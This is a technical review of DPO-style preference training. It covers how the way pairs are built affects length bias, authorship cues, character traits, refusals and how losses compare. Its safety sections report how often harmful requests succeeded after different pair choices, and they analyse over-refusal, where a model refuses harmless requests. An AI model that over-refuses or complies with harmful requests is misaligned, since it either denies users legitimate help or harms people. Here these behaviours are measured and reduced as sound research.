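Penalizing good steps could be a bigger problem here than in short mathematics solutions. The tasks that Zhou and colleagues generated took 11.2 tool calls on average, and a trajectory can fail after ten good searches and one bad one. Their loss, as written, also covers the whole trajectory, including the text that tools return. Unless the implementation leaves that text out, training lowers the probability of web pages that the agent only read.

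CausalFlow applies the step-level approach to agents. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), it finds the step that caused a failure by changing steps and checking how the outcome would differ, then pairs that step with a validated correction. This should give more precise feedback, but the effect of an edit can be hard to check when live websites and other tools keep changing.

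### When similar responses help and when they hurt

CLAIR's results support using responses that differ as little as possible, while Razin and colleagues recommend clearly different ones. Part of the conflict comes from what the two responses share. In the refusal experiment, most pairs contained two refusals, so both responses showed the behavior the developer wanted to strengthen, and their differences were incidental. The responses in Ana's example differ in what the model should learn, and the text they share is incidental.

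Researchers also measure similarity differently. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues counted edits and overlapping tokens, while Razin and colleagues found that similarity in the model's hidden vectors predicted displacement and the number of edits didn't. A one-digit correction is a tiny edit, but the model's hidden vectors for the two versions may or may not be nearly the same.

Displacement also occurs with unedited pairs. Under DPO, the implicit rewards in all four of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' datasets rose briefly and then stayed low, as they did under APO-down. The separately sampled solutions in Pang and colleagues' experiment also lost probability. Even when editing removes irrelevant differences, the chosen response can still need protection.

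A shared prefix keeps the loss from directly penalising the correct opening, but the chosen response's next token can still lose probability. Choosing 8 over 6 after identical text is the same set-up as the single-token experiments, where the chosen token sometimes lost most of its probability to a third token, such as 7 in this case. The small changes in Step-DPO's MATH and GSM8K scores suggest that this rarely does serious harm, although one model in Xu and colleagues' study lost 3.7 points on a test of university-level science problems.

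The position of the edit should also matter. If only the last line changes, the loss terms for the text before it cancel, but if the first line changes, every later token follows different text. The loss then raises the probability of a later sentence in the preferred response and lowers the probability of the same sentence in the rejected one. Step-DPO avoids this by ending both responses at the step containing the error. CLAIR doesn't, because its revisions can change any part of the answer.

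Two of the experiments changed the loss while keeping the pairs the same, so the evidence is most direct for the loss. Replacing DPO with APO-zero raised CLAIR's best gain from 0.55 to 7.65 points on the June test, but only from 5.05 to 5.95 on the August one. Adding the imitation term raised GSM8K accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1% in Pang and colleagues' first round. Both changes train the model to raise the probability of the chosen response independently of the rejected one. Neither experiment varied how similar the responses were or where they diverged, so the separate effects of similarity and edit position remain uncertain.

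## When pairs teach length, style or authorship

Editing one answer to produce the other avoids many of the irrelevant differences that fill ordinary preference datasets. The density-ratio formula implies that training rewards any feature more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. For example, if bullet points are more common in chosen responses, training rewards bullet points even if every annotator ignored them.

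In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) planted a feature like this. They signed each UltraFeedback response with a first name that signals a gender and a race, then simulated 60 annotators who on average favored one group's names by about 1.0 in log-odds. An annotator with this average bias picks the favored name 73% of the time when the answers are equally good. The policy signed with names from each group equally often before DPO, but gave the favored group a probability of 0.96 afterward.

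If a shared bias of c enters the reward, the odds of the feature at the optimum are multiplied by e^(c/β). With c = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A probability of 0.96 corresponds to odds of only 24 to 1, so training can stop far short of this optimum and still produce a very one-sided policy.

### How a small length gap grows

Length is the best-studied case. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF dialogues and Reddit summaries. In both datasets the chosen responses were only a few tokens longer on average than the rejected ones, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

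The density-ratio formula gives a rough idea of why. Suppose the lengths of the chosen, rejected and reference responses all follow bell curves with the same spread, and the two sides differ in nothing else. The reward in the formula, log(π_w/π_l), is then a straight line in length, and the target policy's average length is the reference model's plus

(average chosen length − average rejected length) / β

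The table applies this to the averages that Park and colleagues measured.

| Dataset | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Added length, β = 0.5 | Added length, β = 0.1 | Added length, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 | 75.7 | 3.9 | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 27 | 54 |

At β = 0.1, a length gap of under three tokens lengthens a summary from about 36 tokens to about 63. These figures are only a guide, because real lengths don't follow a bell curve and the two responses in a pair aren't independent. But they are about the right size, and Park and colleagues also found that smaller values of β led to longer answers.

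Park and colleagues conclude instead that DPO's implicit reward extrapolates badly to text unlike its training data. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained policy wrote. They may be right, but a weak correlation inside the dataset doesn't rule out the simpler account. In the bell-curve example for HH-RLHF, an answer 74 tokens (one standard deviation) longer than average earns only about 0.05 more reward, which would be hard to detect among the other things that affect the reward.

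The lengthening also happened early. On HH-RLHF, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so some of that early gain may not reflect better quality.

### The length gap in Olmo 3's pairs

*Olmo 3* reports much larger length gaps in the data for its Instruct models, which answer without writing out their reasoning. Some pairs were built with the same delta learning recipe as the reasoning models' data, and others by having GPT-4.1 judge answers from several models. The chosen response was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and more than 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta learning pairs. Model judges tend to prefer long answers, and larger models tend to write them.

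The developers removed pairs from the chat and multi-turn data if the two responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This made the DPO model's answers substantially shorter, but it also lowered scores on mathematics tests such as AIME and MATH, where writing out more working helps. The developers accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the model with shorter answers in informal comparisons.

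The next stage, reinforcement learning, reversed the drop in scores. The model with length control ended up scoring higher than the one without, and its training was steadier. The developers suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model made better use of its 8,000-token answer limit because it began with a more concise style.

The filter limits the length difference within each pair, but it doesn't ensure that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. If the chosen responses in the remaining pairs are 50 tokens longer on average, training still rewards length, though less than before.

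### A judge that prefers short answers

DPO can also make answers too short. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used it to rid a Chinese model with 0.6 billion parameters of stock phrases and stiff written style. A larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared the small model's essays in pairs, and Qian kept the pairs on which two separate judgments agreed. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, and the shorter essay won in 68% of the pairs Qian kept.

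| Training | Median length in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 237 |
| DPO, 89 pairs | 151 |
| DPO, 240 pairs | 75 |
| DPO, 90 pairs with lengths within 30 characters | 121 |
| DPO with an imitation term of weight 0.1, 240 pairs | 156 |
| DPO with an imitation term of weight 0.3, 240 pairs | 173 |

Matching the lengths of the two essays in each pair didn't stop the answers from getting shorter. The 90 matched pairs shortened answers less than the full 240 did, but the fairer comparison is with the first 89 pairs, a set of about the same size. Those pairs weren't closely matched, and they shortened answers even less. Qian's explanation is that informal writing tends to be brief, so a judge that prefers an informal style teaches brevity even when the two essays are about the same length.

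The imitation term restored some of the length. At a weight of 0.3 it also undid the change in style, but at 0.1 the model kept the new style and won 77% of blind comparisons with the untrained model. There were only 24 comparisons, and the model that judged them had also labeled the training pairs. The lengths are uncertain because Qian's text gives higher values than the table for the last three models (170, 213 and 246), although their order is the same.

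### Correcting the data or correcting the loss

Park and colleagues left the data alone and changed the loss. They subtracted a cost of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated DPO's derivation, which gives

loss = −log σ( margin + α · |y⁺| − α · |y⁻| )

Other papers call this R-DPO. The running example has a 40-token chosen response, a 20-token rejected one and a margin of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the quantity inside σ rises to 0.7, and the weight on the pair falls from 0.378 to 0.332. If the lengths were swapped, the weight would instead rise to 0.426. The loss therefore gives a pair less weight when length could explain the label and more when the annotator preferred the shorter answer.

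Models trained with this loss wrote answers much closer in length to the SFT model's. At the same β, their win rates barely changed. The clearer benefit was that developers could lower β without getting longer answers. Regularised models with a low β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

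The correction was much weaker when *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied R-DPO to iterative DPO, where the model writes new responses for each round. The average response length fell only from 1,709 to 1,613, and subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced it to 1,689. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's objective is sensitive to length. The paper changes how the loss counts the likelihood of long responses, and reports answers that are 10% to 40% shorter.

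Instead of setting the strength of the correction by hand, Ferrara and colleagues estimate it during training. Let g be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Their loss is

loss = −log σ( margin + θ · (g⁺ − g⁻) )

where θ is the annotators' bias, and training adjusts it along with the policy. A developer who knows which annotator labeled each pair can fit a separate θ for each of them. On the signed responses, this removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the lengthening without lowering judged quality.

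Preference labels alone can't distinguish a bias that all annotators share from a real advantage. If every annotator prefers long answers, the data look the same whether long answers are better or the annotators are wrong. Ferrara and colleagues prove this and conclude that the developer has to decide how often the policy should show a feature such as length. By default, their method keeps the feature about as common as it is in the reference model.

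Filtering the data needs no coefficient and works with any loss, but it discards pairs. For example, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, drop every pair whose responses differ by more than 100 words. Changing the loss keeps all the pairs. SimPO's division by length is a different kind of change because it leaves the annotators' preference for long responses in the labels.

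Both approaches work only on features that the developer has thought of, and both can miss related features. Ferrara and colleagues planted a gender bias and a race bias, and found that correcting only one left the other in place and didn't fully remove the one they corrected. Qian's length-matched pairs failed in a similar way.

The other weakness is that length can be useful. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) teaches a model facts from news articles and stories with synthetic preference pairs. The method made the model much more verbose, but the extra text was often the passage the model needed to recall. On questions that only this model got right, the extra text typically contained the answer. With too much training, the model began to repeat one sentence until it reached the length limit.

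### Learning who wrote the answer

When one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, any difference between the two models' writing also distinguishes chosen from rejected responses. The policy can then lower the loss by writing more like the first model and less like the second.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested what this does to safety. They ran the same SFT, on general and safety data, on six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and changed only where the responses came from. Finally, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

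The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for three of the models, and the average over all six.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55 |
| Dataset's chosen response | The model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 57 |
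| Dataset's chosen response | Dataset's rejected response | 27 | 25 | 41 | 26 |
| Best of a pool from 11 models | Worst of the pool | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses for the last two rows. Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for every model. The problem seemed specific to safety, because when Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from general prompts, the resulting models scored nearly the same on five standard benchmarks.

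The paper attributes the result to how easily the chosen and rejected responses can be told apart. When GPT-4o's answers were chosen over the model's own, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly. With self-generated pairs, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped. Across all the datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the responses were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. If they are too easy to separate, the model can rely on style, and if they are too hard, there may be no consistent safety difference to learn.

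DPO's weighting makes this plausible. The weight on a pair starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 once stylistic cues have raised the pair's margin to 5. Anything the model could still learn about safety from that pair then gets about one seventy-fifth of the original weight.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the two rows that use the dataset's chosen responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the model's own raised the average attack rate from 26% to 57%. The labels could also have contributed, because nobody checked whether the dataset's answer was safer than the model's. Some pairs may have taught the model to prefer the more harmful answer.

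The comparison between the last two rows is fairer to mixed sources, because a reward model labeled both kinds of pair. The gap there is only 8 points, so much of the difference between 54% and 14% may come from having a reward model label the pairs, rather than from having one author write both responses.

Wang and colleagues also tried to find which cue revealed an answer's author. Pairing dataset answers with the model's own gave an attack rate of 51%. Matching average lengths gave 49%, removing formatting marks gave 60%, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant gave 53%. With 100 requests per test, none of these differences is clearly more than chance. Removing one cue may have little effect when a model can recognise an author from many other cues.

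By contrast, self-generated pairs made models refuse less in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, because most of those pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues' models complied more readily, so the reward model probably received more pairs with one safe and one harmful answer.

### Teaching a trait on purpose

If a model can learn any difference between the chosen and rejected responses, a developer can create the difference they want it to learn. Yang, Klein and colleagues did this in *RLCD* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. One model answers each request twice, for example once with an instruction to be harmless and once with an instruction to be harmful. The answer to the harmless instruction becomes the chosen response without any judge. The original method trains a reward model on these pairs and then uses reinforcement learning, but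 the same pairs would work with DPO. RLCD did better than having a model judge two answers to the same prompt, and better than SFT on the chosen responses.

The negative answer shows which parts of the positive one matter. SFT on the harmless answers alone would teach everything in them, including habits that the model has under either instruction. When both answers in a pair come from the same model, those habits are equally common on both sides and cancel, leaving the effect of the instruction.

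The choice of negative also sets how strong the trait becomes. Suppose 80% of the answers written under the good instruction are warm, as are 20% of the model's ordinary answers and 5% of those written under an instruction to be cold. With β = 1 and ordinary answers as negatives, the target policy is warm 80% of the time, the same rate as the chosen answers. With cold answers as negatives, it is warm 95% of the time. At the usual smaller values of β, both targets are close to 100%, so the model may exaggerate the trait unless training stops early. This happened in the earlier experiment, where a preference for three headings over two led to 81 headings.

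Character training gives a chat model a lasting personality. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues wrote descriptions of 11 characters, such as a humorous one and a malevolent one. A larger teacher model answered prompts in character, and its answers became the chosen responses. The rejected responses were ordinary answers from the model in training. Its reward under the density-ratio formula splits into two parts:

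log(teacher in character / student) = log(teacher in character / ordinary teacher) + log(ordinary teacher / student)

The first part is the character and the second is authorship, so the student learns to sound like both the character and the teacher. If the student could play the character well enough to write both answers, the authorship part would disappear.

A trait that appears in every pair, whatever the prompt, is likely to spread to other prompts, because nothing in the data ties it to particular ones. Qian's informal style carried over to eight essay prompts that were not in the training set, though they were of the same kind. Maiya and colleagues found broader changes, including in which traits the models displayed when given a choice. The characters also held up better under adversarial prompts than characters set by a system prompt. But their method follows DPO with a round of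 SFT on the model's reflections about itself, so the pairs may not be the only cause of these results.

### Refusals that depend on the request

Training a model to refuse harmful requests should not make it refuse every prompt. Suppose training can shift the model's log-odds of refusing by an amount a on all requests, and by an extra amount b on harmful ones only. Training on a pair in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer pushes a and b up equally. If all the pairs are like this, nothing pushes a down, so the model also refuses more harmless requests.

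When the request is harmless and a helpful answer is chosen over a refusal, the pair lowers a and leaves b unchanged. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, their effects on a cancel at the start of training and only b grows. By this argument, using only harmful answers as negatives leads to over-refusal, while adding refusals of harmless requests as negatives teaches the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests should resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Otherwise the model could fit both kinds of pair by refusing any request that contains alarming words.

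Only safety scores that cover both kinds of request can show which of these has happened. About a tenth of the prompts in Olmo 3's Instruct preference data came from three safety datasets. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores before and after DPO, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: refuses harmful requests | 87.7 | 94.3 |
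| XSTest: handles safe and unsafe requests that look alike | 91.3 | 93.1 |
| WildJailbreak: refuses disguised harmful requests | 80.9 | 72.5 |
| WildJailbreak: answers harmless requests | 88.1 | 96.4 |

The first two rows suggest that the model got better at telling harmful direct requests from harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, it only became more willing to answer, and the average of the two WildJailbreak scores barely changed from 84.5 after DPO. These results are for the whole preference dataset, most of which had nothing to do with safety, so they don't show which pairs caused the changes.

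Wang and colleagues also counted how many answers to harmful requests lacked a stock refusal phrase. Mistral-7B-v0.3 gave harmful answers at almost the same rate after training on the 11-model pool (5%) as after training on self-generated pairs (3%). However, only 12% of the pool-trained model's answers lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 68% for the model trained on its own answers. Training on the pool may have taught the model to refuse in set phrases, while the model trained on its own answers more often avoided harm in some other way or wrote something irrelevant. The pool-trained model seems more likely to refuse harmless requests too, but Wang and colleagues didn't test any.

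Labeling pairs by model size can make the student more or less likely to refuse harmless requests, depending on which model refuses them more often. If the smaller model does, its refusals become negatives and the student learns to help. If the larger model does, the student learns to over-refuse. A developer can check which case applies before training by counting each model's refusals, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

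## How much the loss matters when the data are the same

A paper that introduces a preference loss usually reports that the new loss beats DPO. The improvement may come from the loss itself or from the settings used for each method. A fair test trains the same starting model with each loss, using the same pairs and the same amount of training, and tunes the learning rate and β separately for each loss. It also needs several training runs per loss and a benchmark that doesn't reward length.

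Each loss must be tuned separately because β has a different scale in each. A β of 0.1 is common for DPO but far too small for SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens.

A single setting can matter more than the choice of loss. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tested five values of one parameter in a new loss by training a Zephyr 7B model with each. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.1% before training and ranged from 2.4% to 23.5% afterward, depending on the value.

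A short search can also find a good setting for each loss without showing which loss is best. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) used 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset in continuous control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot. Most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. Language models may behave differently, but their training runs cost much more, so researchers can run fewer trials.

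### Eight losses on a common footing

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight losses, using about 651 GPU-days of compute. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The paper classes NCA, APO-zero, Cal-DPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) as pointwise, because they also depend on the level of each score. Cal-DPO adds a target for each log-ratio to a DPO term. ASFT trains the model as a classifier that accepts the chosen response and refuses the rejected one.

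ORPO and ASFT normally train a base model in one stage, with an SFT term inside the loss. To compare them with the other losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT term into a separate first stage and put a β in front of the log odds. The first change alone made a large difference for ORPO. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback:

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
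|---|---|---|
| One stage from the base model | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT, then the full loss with its SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT, then the comparison term alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 when trained from the same SFT model, so ORPO went from far behind DPO to level with it. In the main experiment, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised ORPO's score by another 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3.

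Gorbatovski and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.1 8B, using each loss's best settings. They ran SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then trained the model with each loss on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. ArenaHard is a set of difficult user requests, and a model judges the responses.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | ArenaHard |
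|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 10.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 |

ORPO leads DPO by 4.9 points on the uncorrected score but by only 1.4 after correcting for length. The corrected scores have standard errors of about 0.8, so the four pairwise losses are practically tied.

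The gap between the two groups is clearer. The pairwise losses average 27.7 and the pointwise ones 22.6, and every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one in all three columns. Eight losses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the grouping were irrelevant, a given column would have this ordering one time in 70.

More tuning for the pairwise losses can't explain the gap, because NCA had 36 combinations of β and learning rate, while DPO had 18 and SimPO had 7. But three of the pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, so a lower one might have helped them. Each score is also the loss's best result on the test itself, which inflates it. Averaging the scores from each loss's three best settings reduces this problem, and every pairwise loss still scored higher than the pointwise ones.

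The gap was less consistent elsewhere. With Llama 3.2 3B, all eight losses scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2. On Reddit summaries, seven of them beat the reference summaries 90% to 93% of the time, and ASFT did so 87%. With Mistral 7B, the pairwise losses were ahead again, but SimPO led Cal-DPO by only 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. On ArenaHard, SimPO beat IPO by 6.4 points, so two pairwise losses can differ as much as the two groups do.

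Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics pairs from UltraInteract. Each of the eight losses raised the SFT model's average score on six tests by 6 to 9 points, and no two losses differed by more than about 2 points. The two groups' scores overlapped for the 7B model but not for the 14B one.

In these tests DPO beat NCA, by 30.2% to 28.6% at 7B and 32.8% to 30.8% at 14B. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on UltraInteract, where NCA was ten points ahead for a Mistral model. They used β = 0.1 for both losses, but that was also DPO's best β for the 7B Qwen model, so a poor β for DPO probably doesn't explain the difference. The learning rate, the base model or the SFT stage might.

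### Is pairwise against pointwise the right division?

The cleanest experiment keeps the definition of the score the same and changes only whether the loss compares the two responses' scores or treats them separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with two more scores, one from AlphaPO (a relative of SimPO) and one based on the forward KL divergence. The table gives the average results on the mathematics tests.

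| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version did better than the pointwise one each time, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. But even in a pairwise loss, using the forward KL score gave results 3.4 to 4.4 points worse than using DPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score is secondary. That fits the results for the scores in DPO, SimPO and ORPO, but a bad score can evidently reduce performance more than a pointwise loss does.

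Pointwise losses may waste some of the model's capacity because, unlike pairwise losses, they also train the model to adjust the overall level of the scores for each prompt. In a toy experiment with small neural networks, raising both scores for half of the prompts made pointwise losses fall behind pairwise ones for medium-sized networks, but not for the smallest or largest ones.

The explanation fits NCA less well at β = 0.0003, the value that worked best for Llama 3.1 8B. If the log-ratios are +100 and −100, NCA pushes the chosen response up with weight 0.239 and the rejected one down with weight 0.246. These weights differ by only 3%, so the loss puts very little pressure on the overall level. The explanation also predicts no gap when a task is too easy or too hard for the model, so it is difficult to test without first measuring how hard the task is for the model.

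### Twenty variants and five seeds

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. The model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, and the pairs came from its own solutions to GSM8K problems. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems. After correction for the 19 comparisons, no alternative was significantly better, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

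SimPO's result conflicts with the tuned comparison, where it tied with DPO, and the settings probably explain much of the difference. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. To meet that target margin, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable. Few pairs will reach that margin, so the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart at nearly full strength. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO results with β between 0.5 and 20.

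The lack of a significant winner is also weak evidence that the other losses are equal. ORPO scored 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO, and an ordinary 95% interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 7 points. Li puts the effect of the loss at about one point, but even without SimPO the averages range from 41.7% to 53.9%. The seeds are also doubtful, because a bug had kept them from taking effect in many of the study's runs, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical training losses across all five seeds.

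DPO-Positive came second, at 53.6%. Like ORPO, which has an SFT term, it is designed to keep the probability of the chosen response from falling. SFT alone reached 54.4% in a related experiment with the same model, so the benefit of both losses on these problems may come from imitating correct solutions.

The ranking on GSM8K changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of the main preference losses at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%. Each score has a sampling error of about one point, and part of SimPO's lead came from putting answers in the exact format the test required. The differences largely vanished on other benchmarks. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO, KTO, SimPO, SFT and a reinforcement learning method were within 0.6 points of each other on MATH and within 0.5 on the average of three general benchmarks.

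### How new losses are compared with DPO

Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO in 2024 and reported that it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. That gap was for a base Mistral model, which scored 21.5% with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO. They tuned DPO, but the smallest β they tried was 0.01.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a base Mistral model on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and found that the best β for DPO was 0.005. SimPO scored 23.1%. DPO beat every pointwise loss but not IPO, so DPO's score was between 22.5% and 24.5%. Most of the original gap between SimPO and DPO had disappeared, mainly because DPO scored much higher than it had originally. Other training details also differed, so the smaller β may not be the only reason.

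A more recent example is MMPO, from *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025). The paper tuned DPO, SimPO and MMPO with the same procedure, trying six learning rates and then four values of β between 0.01 and 0.5. This range excludes the values of 2 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO, and the values below 0.01 that worked best for DPO on UltraFeedback with the 8B Llama and Mistral models. The paper then ran six more trials to tune SimPO's target margin and eleven to tune a parameter specific to MMPO, but no more for DPO.

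The paper also chose the settings with which the model ranked the most held-out pairs correctly. Meng and colleagues had found that a larger target margin can improve ranking accuracy while making the model's answers worse, so this procedure may not have found the best settings for any of the three losses.

Some losses need more tuning than others. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three settings for KTO and one for DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* says that the extra settings in SimPO and KTO give them more ways to fit a benchmark. A developer who can do only a few training runs may do better with a loss that has fewer settings, even if another would perform better after a full search.

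### Loss effects beside data effects

Geng and colleagues repeated their weak-pair recipe with SimPO, training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to the 1.5B model's. They tried four combinations of β and γ and two dataset sizes. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 62.4, compared with 63.4 under DPO, so the recipe doesn't depend on DPO. The one-point difference may be partly luck, because the DPO figure is the best of five runs. Keeping DPO but replacing the pairs with responses from the 1.5B and 0.5B models lowered the average by 4.1 points.

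The gap between the two losses was much larger on AlpacaEval 2 alone. The table compares that gap with others on the same benchmark, all corrected for length and for models with 8 billion parameters.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Win rates | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairwise losses | UltraFeedback pairs | 26.8 to 28.3 | 1.4 | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
| All eight losses | UltraFeedback pairs | 20.8 to 28.3 | 7.4 | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
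| SimPO or DPO | Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs | 28.4 to 36.1 | 7.7 | Geng and colleagues |
| Original Tülu 3 data or Qwen pairs | DPO | 32.8 to 36.1 | 3.3 | Geng and colleagues |
| Quality of the chosen response | DPO | 25.8 to 36.5 | 10.7 | Pan and colleagues |
| Quality of the rejected response | DPO | 33.6 to 36.5 | 2.9 | Pan and colleagues |

Results vary most with the quality of the chosen responses and least with the choice among tuned pairwise losses. But the order isn't always the same, since switching from DPO to SimPO lowered performance more than switching from the Qwen pairs to the original Tülu 3 data. The size of each difference also depends on how extreme the options were. Pan and colleagues' lowest tier was deliberately poor, and few developers would choose it.

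D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made a better comparison by varying both the loss and the pairs in one experiment, using their four datasets and MixEval-Hard. With the loss fixed at DPO, APO-zero or APO-down, the best gain varied by 6.0 to 10.8 points across datasets. With the dataset fixed, it varied across those losses by less than 2 points on the two datasets in which a judge had ranked the responses, and by 4.8 to 8.7 points on the two in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the chosen responses. The pairs mattered more overall, but how much the loss mattered depended on the pairs. The spread across datasets also looks somewhat larger because there were four datasets and only three losses.

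There is also a theoretical reason to expect the data to have a large effect. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, DPO becomes highly sensitive to the distribution of preference data when no policy the model can represent matches the true reward.

Similar comparisons are missing for other outcomes. Wang and colleagues measured how different pairs affected attacks on safety training, but used only DPO. In mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the loss and Lee and colleagues varied the pairs, but the two studies used different models and tests, so their spreads can't be compared directly.

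### When to choose a different loss

The clearest reason to use a loss other than DPO is that the feedback doesn't come in pairs, since KTO can use such feedback and DPO can't. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't test KTO, but in Li's comparison KTO scored within a point of DPO even on paired data.

In theory, a loss that limits the margin should help when labels are noisy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends IPO for labels from crowdworkers or error-prone AI judges, and for training that makes several passes through the data. This is advice rather than a test result. IPO and DPO were practically tied on UltraFeedback, where a model supplied the labels, so any advantage for IPO may appear only with noisier labels or longer training.

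When responses have scalar rewards, such as ratings out of ten, InfoNCA and NCA can use the size of the differences, which DPO discards. A developer who has ratings doesn't necessarily need a new loss, though, because they can also use the ratings to select pairs with a wide gap and then train with DPO.

The case for changing the loss is stronger when the chosen and rejected responses are very similar, because the chosen response can then lose probability more easily. On CLAIR's edited pairs, for example, APO-zero did better than DPO. Adding an imitation term is another option, but its weight matters. Pang and colleagues improved mathematics results with a very small weight, while ORPO did much worse with its full SFT term when the model had already been through SFT.

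If there isn't enough memory for a reference model, Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest ORPO or SimPO, which matched DPO after tuning. Both did worse than DPO and IPO when the SFT stage used only 1% to 5% of UltraChat, so they are safer choices after more SFT.
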